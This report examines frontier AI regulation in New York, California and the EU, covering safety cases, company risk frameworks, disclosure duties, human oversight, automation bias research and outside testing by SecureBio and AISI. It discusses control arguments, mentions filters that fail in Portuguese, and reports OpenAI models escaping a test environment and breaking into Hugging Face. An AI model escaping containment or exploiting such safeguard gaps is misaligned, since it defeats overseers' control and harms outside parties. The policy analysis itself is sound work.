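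New York nearly had an adequacy requirement too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required appropriate safeguards and prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing crimes on its own. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed the prohibition.

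The ban differed from a licence because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. Instead, as in negligence law, a court would have asked whether a reasonable company would have released it. The usual objection is that developers can't know in advance what a judge will consider unreasonable. This is a fair concern, especially in a field with few settled standards, though courts apply the same test to surgeons and bridge builders. The Code handles this problem somewhat better because developers commit to measurable tiers beforehand and can see when they are approaching one.

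California deliberately did not require companies' risk management to be adequate. Singer and colleagues describe S.B. 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies what they say about it. The reasoning is that rules written too early may lock in practices that don't work, so the state should collect evidence first. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against a general duty such as New York's, which would have let courts consider new evidence as it arrived.

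### Safety cases

Under any adequacy rule, a developer must show that its model is safe enough. One method is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. It starts with a main claim, such as "selling access to Heron will not noticeably increase the damage from cyberattacks", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is supported by something a reader can check.

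Stelling and colleagues list the arguments that developers typically use: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

Inability is the simplest of these to test, but it stops working as models improve. Models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, as Singer and colleagues note, so for cyberattacks the leading developers can hardly rely on it any more. Heron, with its 38 percent success rate, can't rely on it either. Its developer needs a control argument, which might rest on these claims:

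- Heron and its filters refuse nearly all requests for help with intrusions, in every language it handles well.
- Staff cut off users who keep trying before they get far.
- Nobody can steal the weights.

The Portuguese result disproves the claim about refusals, so the case for general release fails. The company might still be able to justify releasing Heron to a dozen vetted security firms, because that case would depend on identity checks and contracts instead of refusals. If the company published the weights, it could no longer enforce its filters or cut users off, and most of the control argument would no longer apply. An alignment argument is more useful for the scenario where Heron attacks a network without being asked.

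A safety case shows which evidence its conclusion depends on and what would overturn it. The Code requires something close to this. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The weakness is that the company chooses the claims and gathers the evidence. If nobody there thinks to test the model in Portuguese, for example, the safety case can be logical and still wrong, so it needs a reviewer who actively looks for flaws.

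### How good the companies' frameworks are

Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded them all on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with their reasons and quotations from the framework. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

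They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

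The absolute scores call for some caution. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company doesn't organise its work the way SaferAI recommends. The graders also checked frameworks for written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. The comparison with the combined best practices is more informative, since at least one company has already made each of those commitments.

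Several of the gaps are in steps the Code now requires. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

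The most serious finding for the state laws is that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Such commitments are almost impossible to violate, so legally requiring companies to follow them achieves very little. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a means of holding companies to account.

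Some of the gaps would be hard for any company to close. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: those on which science has no agreed answer, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but companies don't do it. A missing risk officer is clearly a failure to act, while safeguards against loss of control are largely an unsolved scientific problem. This fits the table, in which companies could gain most in governance, where they can copy banks or airlines, and least in risk analysis.

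Ziosi and colleagues also find a problem at the start of the process, because most existing AI standards assume a system with a narrow purpose that a company can state and work from. A frontier model has no such purpose, and what it can do depends on the prompts, tools and software that other people add later. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Few companies therefore have much practice in the scenario step the Code asks for, and it specifies only that the number and detail of the scenarios should be "appropriate".

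### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI counts such frameworks among the foundations of S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

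Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had once hoped for. Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

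Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic had revised it three more times by 26 May. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

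The company's argument has some merit. If rivals would carry on, a pause by Anthropic alone would remove one of the more careful developers and leave the dangerous models on the market. But competition was the most foreseeable reason for wanting to break the promise, and a commitment to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. ARI says that all three leading developers have now retreated from their commitments or worked around them, and it wants the government to set the standard.

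California's law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made the change. The law allows a developer to remove a pause commitment from a covered framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York's original ban would have applied whatever the framework said. Under the EU's Code, a signatory facing an unacceptable risk must hold back even if its competitors do not. The signatory could still try to write acceptance criteria that count only the risk its model adds to what competitors already sell, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether those criteria keep the risk acceptable.

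## Documentation and publication

After assessing a model's risks, a developer must write up the results, and the law determines who may read them. A company that releases a frontier model in both the EU and California must produce at least five documents. The public gets the less detailed ones, while the most detailed go to officials or stay in the company's files until officials ask for them.

The developer writes every document in the table. "Release" here means placing the model on the market in the EU, or deploying it in California.

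| Document | Main contents | Who may read it | When it is due | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Design, data, training compute, energy use, tests | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Ready by release | Ten years after release |
| EU information for companies building on the model | Capabilities, limits, technical requirements, origin of the data | Those companies | By release; further answers within 14 days of a request | Ten years after release |
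| EU summary of training content | What the developer trained the model on | Anyone | By release | Article 53 sets no period |
| Model Report under the EU's Code | Test results, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risk | The AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | No period for the report itself; ten years for the records of tests and safeguards |
| California transparency report | Basic facts; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | Anyone | Before release or at the same time | Five years for redacted passages |

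The ten-year periods come from the Code of Practice, so they bind only the companies that signed it.

### What the documents contain

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires technical documentation for every general-purpose model except some open-weight ones. *Annex XI* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) lists the required contents, including the number of parameters, the source of the data and how the company filtered it, the training compute, and the energy used. For models with systemic risk, the company must also describe its test methods and results and any adversarial testing.

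A company that never measured its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Heron's training took 52 days on 20,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.2 kilowatts, training used about 30 million kilowatt-hours. Researchers outside the company usually have to guess these figures, but the AI Office can ask the company for them.

The AI Office has to request this documentation to see it. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces another part of the Code, says that each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The documentation is kept for ten years, and much of it will probably not be read in that time.

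Companies that build on a model get a different set of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the number of parameters, the maximum input length and the origin of the training data, but not training compute or energy. The information must also give these companies a good understanding of the model's limitations, because a bank that wants to build a customer service tool on Heron needs to know where the model works badly. If the documents don't say how well Heron handles Portuguese, the bank can ask, and a developer that signed the Code normally has 14 days to answer. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

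The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template. The summary is more useful to authors who want to know whether a company used their work than to anyone worried about cyberattacks. According to the digest of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a separate state law similarly requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians.

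The Model Report covers danger in far more detail. Under the European Commission's Code, it must contain the company's detailed reasons for accepting the risk, all relevant test results, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The company must describe how it uses the model to develop or test other models, and how it expects to improve the model over the next six months.

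The company must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Five samples are likely to miss a rare failure. Suppose 2 percent of the requests in Heron's cyber test are in Portuguese, and Heron helps with one in five of those and refuses all the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.4 percent, and five samples have a 2 percent chance of including a failure. The AI Office would need about 750 samples for a 95 percent chance. It may ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect that five are too few.

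California's transparency report can be much shorter. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The law sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries. A developer may put them in its system card, the technical report that leading companies usually publish with a new model.

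The act requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic facts, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a startup that publishes nothing breaks the law without risking a fine under it.

### Late reports and similar models

A Model Report is due "by the time" the model goes on the market, so a company can meet the deadline by delivering it on launch day. The AI Office may then have no time to read the report before release.

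The company can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must send an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for accepting the risk and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The test results, safeguard details and outside evaluators' reports can come later, with the full report. If Heron launches on 1 March, those parts could arrive around 22 March, by which time thousands of people may already have copies if the model is open-weight.

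Under the Code, a company must still write a Model Report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and must justify the comparison in it. The report will usually be shorter, because the company can skip outside evaluations and need not repeat earlier work that still holds. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary or send the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in any Model Report, as far as their size requires.

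Suppose Heron's developer used these exemptions for a cheaper version of Heron, and Heron later turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Heron can then no longer serve as the safe reference model, and the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped. That is a long time if the cheaper version is dangerous in the same way.

### What a developer may leave out

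The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the company require them. This exception could matter for American developers because their government tests models on a classified cyber benchmark, and European officials might never see the results. Those officials must keep the information they receive confidential.

The public has much weaker rights. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if disclosed. A reader who finds no summary can't tell whether the company forgot to publish one, decided it was unnecessary, or treated the model as similar to an earlier one.

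California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose testers find that Heron 2 refuses questions about biological weapons in English but answers some of them in Portuguese. The developer has a strong case for removing the prompts from the report, since anyone could copy them. Removing the finding that safeguards are weaker in Portuguese is harder to justify, at least once the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer reported that Heron 2 reliably refuses such questions while knowing otherwise, it would probably break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does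 not cover statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

### GPT-6 Astra's system card

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says addresses both California's law and the EU's Code. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each category.

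GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's system card contains no risk tiers and no section for any of the four categories. In the card, OpenAI instead assesses the model under its older Preparedness Framework and rates the model's cyber capability "critical", the highest level. The table compares these contents with the legal requirements, assuming that OpenAI follows the Code.

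| Subject | Public information California requires | Information the Code requires for the AI Office | What the public has for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Summary of the assessment and its result | Risk estimate, full results, methods and samples | A "critical" rating under the older framework, but no tier |
| Loss of control | Summary of the assessment and its result | Risk estimate, full results, methods and samples | No tier and, according to critics, no assessment |
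| Manipulation | Probably nothing, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out | Risk estimate, full results, methods and samples | No tier |
| Reasons for going ahead | Nothing specific | Detailed justification, with safety margins | Whatever OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Parameters, training compute, energy | Nothing | Technical documentation, on request | Whatever OpenAI chooses to publish |
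| Plans for the next six months | Nothing | A general description | Whatever OpenAI chooses to publish |

OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers and put them in a confidential Model Report for the AI Office. That would answer a European complaint but would hardly answer a Californian one, because California requires a public summary of the assessments a company carries out under its framework. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework, which is also a violation in California.

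OpenAI's best defence is that the two frameworks describe one process. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. On this view, the "critical" rating and the cyber assessment are the same thing. The defence is weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog that made the complaint, says the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

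### Compliance since January 2026

The first accusation under California's law came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards also depended on how autonomously the model could work.

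Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This is the most persuasive part of its case, because a company that interprets its own rule after a launch will nearly always choose the reading that permits the launch.

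By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. Forlini found no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6, or the GPT-5.6 preview that OpenAI released in June. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. The Midas Project campaigns against weak safety practices and is not neutral, but anyone can check whether the tiers are missing by comparing the framework with the system cards. A court would have to decide whether their absence is illegal, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

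Attorney General Rob Bonta is separately investigating OpenAI over an incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the escape in July. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in that investigation on 29 September. The department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. Subpoenas could make the five-year retention rule useful, since the law gives officials no routine access to redacted passages.

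In Europe, outsiders can check much less. They could notice if a company hadn't published a summary of its training content, but only the AI Office would see that a Model Report was late or lacked detail. Unless the Office publishes what it finds with the enforcement powers it gained in August, Europeans will have to take its word that companies are reporting properly.

### How much disclosure achieves without a standard

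Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared S.B. 53 with a set of AI principles and concluded that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It argues that stronger regulation would require companies to demonstrate what they can do and someone to verify it. The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have scored higher because it included mandatory audits and allowed bans on deployment. The analysis appeared in January, so it assesses the law's text rather than its results.

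Events since then support part of this criticism. OpenAI faced a public accusation in February and still released three more system cards without the tiers it had promised in May. The fines are also small. If the attorney general treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, it would be $12 million. The law does not specify which way to count. The draft Great American AI Act would punish delay more harshly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would count each day as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could bring fines of up to $30 million.

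The Midas Project could make its September complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework with specific promises, which it wrote with SB 53 in mind. Since the start of 2026, a critic who finds a gap between the company's promises and its conduct can point to a possible violation of the law rather than just hypocrisy, and an employee who assesses these risks can report it to the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation. Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for better rules later, and by that measure it has begun to work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it.

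Companies still have a reason to promise less. If OpenAI deleted the tiers from its framework, the Midas Project would have nothing to compare the next system card against.

A minimum standard for the contents would remove much of that incentive. California could require each transparency report to state, for every catastrophic risk, the company's threshold, the test result and the safety margin. Singer and colleagues already list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state has to make. Companies would still set their own thresholds, but they could no longer omit the test results. The EU's Code requires nearly all of this information, though in a report that the Midas Project can't read.

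## Logging and human oversight

The AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic records of what they do during use, and requires that people can step in when a system goes wrong. The system's maker has to build in support for both before launch. These duties don't apply to models as such, so Heron's developer can sell access to Heron without meeting either. But a bank that uses Heron to decide who gets a loan must meet both, and it needs the developer's help. For credit scoring, the duties have been postponed and start on 2 December 2027.

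### What the Act requires

*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people notice dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after release and monitor its daily operation. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match. Makers of other high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, must decide for themselves which events to record.

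The maker must keep the logs that it controls, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which refers to Article 19 for the details. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer the same duty. Both must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months seems too short for loans, because an applicant rejected in March may not complain until the following year, and a bad loan can take even longer to show.

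Banks store the logs required by the EU's AI Act with the documents that EU financial services law already makes them keep. If they follow that law's rules on internal governance, they also satisfy the Act's duty to monitor the AI system. The Act therefore adds less to a bank's obligations than to those of, say, an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary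 competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't set a share of errors that they have to catch.

### A bank that builds on Heron

Suppose a bank in Lisbon builds a credit-scoring system on Heron through the developer's API. Because the bank builds the system and puts it into service for its own use, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it bought the system from a software firm, the firm would be the provider. The bank could also become a provider unintentionally under Article 25 if its loan officers pasted applications into Heron's chat app and asked for a ranking, because this arguably turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk one.

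On 4 May a woman applies for a €20,000 loan. The bank must tell her that it uses an AI system to help decide. Its software sends her payslips to Heron, which estimates her income and returns a score of 540, below the bank's cutoff of 600. Heron has multiplied her monthly salary by twelve, although Portuguese employees usually receive fourteen payments a year, so its estimate is one seventh too low.

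A loan officer who knows how salaries work in Portugal could spot this and approve the loan. If nobody spots it until autumn, the bank can find everyone else it rejected for the same reason only if its logs contain the income figure as well as the score.

| Record | Who normally holds it | Duty to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Application, income estimate, score and time | The bank | At least six months, so far as the system logs them automatically |
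| The loan officer's review and decision | The bank | Not listed for credit scoring, though hard to do without |
| Requests to Heron and its answers | The bank, and the developer if it keeps copies | At least six months for the bank's logs; none for the developer under Articles 12 and 19 |
| Heron's full reasoning before it answered | Often only the developer | None under Articles 12 and 19 |
| Which version of Heron answered | The developer, and the bank if the interface shows it | Arguably the bank, because its logs must help reveal substantial changes |
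| Heron's own tests and safeguards | The developer | Ten years, if it signed the Code of Practice |

The fourth row shows a gap in the law. Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The bank can't log reasoning it never received, and the developer, which is not the provider of the credit-scoring system, has no duty under Article 19 to keep it. That reasoning might be the quickest way to learn why Heron multiplied by twelve.

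Heron's developer must give the bank the information that the Act requires for companies building on a model, including the model's limitations. Article 25 also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply. The bank should ask for notice of new versions, since an update to Heron could suddenly change its scores and might amount to a substantial modification of the bank's own system. But the Act leaves the details to the contract, and a small bank will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

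The bank's staff must be able to intervene in loan decisions. Heron's developer does not have to monitor those decisions, and the bank's customers would probably not want it to. When a loan officer presses stop, the bank's system halts, but Heron continues to serve everyone else. A safe state here presumably means that staff handle the applications, because rejecting every applicant while the system is off would also cause harm.

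To prove all this to an inspector, the bank needs more than a policy. "An organizational chart is not an oversight control," according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article calls for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't show that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

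### Agents

So far Heron has answered one question for each application. Suppose the bank gives the whole job to an agent, a system that carries out many actions in sequence on its own. The agent requests missing documents, queries a credit register, compares figures, writes to the applicant and drafts the decision. Each application takes it 60 actions over four minutes. At 500 applications a day, it takes 30,000 actions daily and about 3.75 million over six months of working days.

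Storing that many records is cheap, but paying people to read them would be expensive. At 30 seconds per action, review would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time employees. Reviewing only the drafted decisions, at five minutes each, would take five or six employees. The bank will surely choose the second option, so its reviewers will see the agent's conclusions without most of the steps that led to them.

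The agent acts every four seconds, so if an officer takes a minute to notice and understand a mistake, the agent has taken 15 more actions by then. Stopping the agent is also harder, because if she halts it after it has told an applicant that the loan is approved but before it has recorded the approval, the bank has made a promise that its files don't show. Article 14 calls for oversight that matches a system's autonomy, so agents, the systems people find hardest to follow, need more oversight.

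Traceability conflicts with privacy. The agent's logs would contain payslips, letters and perhaps medical bills, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than necessary. The bank could delete the text and keep only a list of event types, but then nobody could find the salary error. The logs would also show how many seconds each loan officer spent on each file, which the bank could use to monitor its staff.

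Even complete system logs may not show what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. In the bank's case, a log might show that an officer approved the rejection at 10:42 but not whether she thought checking the income was her job or the agent's. Recording more about the officers would help to establish this, but it would also mean more surveillance of them.

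### Do human overseers catch errors?

Experiments suggest that a person who can override a system cannot be relied on to do so when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than in any system a bank would buy, and people may be even less alert when errors are rare.

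*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an older experiment that distinguishes failing to notice a problem from following bad advice. Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. Those with the computer also often followed its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise. The students were not trained pilots, but they had all the information they needed, which is most of what Article 14 requires overseers to be given.

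*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study from the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

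Some experiments find no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Because the experiments compared two kinds of adviser, people may still trust both too much, but the results suggest that excessive trust isn't always caused by the advice coming from a machine.

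The evidence for the Act's two remedies for automation bias is mixed. The first is making people aware of the bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a later study of one-person and two-person crews by Skitka and colleagues, found that training people about the bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed events that the computer didn't report. The second remedy is a second person, which Article 14 normally requires before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification. In the same study, crews of two did no better than people working alone. However, those crews worked together, while the Act requires two separate checks, which should work better if the second checker doesn't know what the first decided.

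Overseers can also add errors. Suppose the bank's system decides 500 applications a day and gets 10 wrong. Officers catch 45 percent of the wrong decisions, about the same share as the best radiologists did, but they also reverse 5 percent of the 490 correct ones. They fix 4.5 errors and add 24.5, so the bank ends up with 30 wrong decisions instead of 10. To reduce the total, they would have to reverse fewer than 1 percent of the correct decisions, which gets harder as the system becomes more accurate. There are still reasons to keep the officers, since they can hear an applicant out and answer for the decision, but a bank shouldn't count their presence as a safeguard until it has measured their effect on errors.

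*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are easy to use but may miss whether oversight works, with experiments, which take more work and depend on the setting. In such an experiment, a bank could mix 50 applications with known errors into a month's work and count how many its officers catch. If they caught 45 percent, the true detection rate would probably lie between 31 and 59 percent. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than a signed checklist.

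### Duties aimed at developers

The closest equivalent to logging for models is the record-keeping in the Code of Practice. For ten years, signatories keep records of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, tests and safeguards. They must also be able to show the AI Office the main decisions in their risk management. These records cover a developer's choices rather than each use of the model, so they would include the company's reasons for judging Heron safe to sell but not the output Heron gave the bank on 4 May.

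For human oversight, the nearest equivalent is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the 19 November announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, does not mention the clause. According to Targeted News Service, the sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this and a related power to limit the growth of capabilities would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research and development.

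Under the clause, the developer's own researchers would supervise agents that write code and run experiments for the next model. Its purpose differs from that of Article 14, under which a loan officer, for example, protects applicants from a finished system.

CAISI would have to decide how to measure human review. Suppose agents at Heron's developer propose 20,000 code changes a week, and 40 engineers can each review 25 a day. In a five-day week they can review 5,000, a quarter of the total. If CAISI required a person to review every change, the company would need four times as many reviewers or would have to slow down by three quarters. Alternatively, the engineers could spend a quarter of the time on each change and approve nearly everything, which would satisfy a rule that counts approvals. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this is more likely unless CAISI also tests how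 many planted errors the reviewers find.

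## Testing by governments and outside evaluators

A company that tests its own model can miss problems its staff didn't think to look for, as Heron's developer did with Portuguese. It also loses money if it finds a problem that delays the launch. Outside testers help with both. British and American government institutes now test many frontier models before release, but only if the developers agree. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside tests, with exceptions, and a bill in Congress would create licensed private verifiers. None of these testers can block a release on their own authority.

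### Access, time and the report

Outside testers first negotiate access to the model. With only the public version, they can measure how often it refuses requests. To find out whether those refusals hide a dangerous ability, they need a version without safeguards. Developers often supply one to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

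SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable of a private test. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions, close to the ones it meant to launch, on 6 November. The final report was due on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 15 working days, five fewer than the Code of Practice's usual minimum, and only about five of them with the updated versions.

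SecureBio tested the model in three setups, with all its safeguards, with only the external filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The filters had caught these requests throughout, so the public would have been exposed only if the filters failed. Even so, the test led OpenAI to fix the model before launch. The new version's perfect score on the same task a few days later is weaker evidence of a broader fix, because a developer can fix the requests it has heard about and miss similar ones.

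The developer normally sees the findings first. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release. Other outside results appear in the developer's own publication, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has sections on evaluations by the UK government's institute and by Apollo Research, a private safety lab. Readers depend on the developer to summarise the tester's findings fairly, unless the tester also publishes.

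### A British test of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building its testing team since November 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the team the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber test so far.

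Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find, so they had to find their own way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no internet access.

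Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

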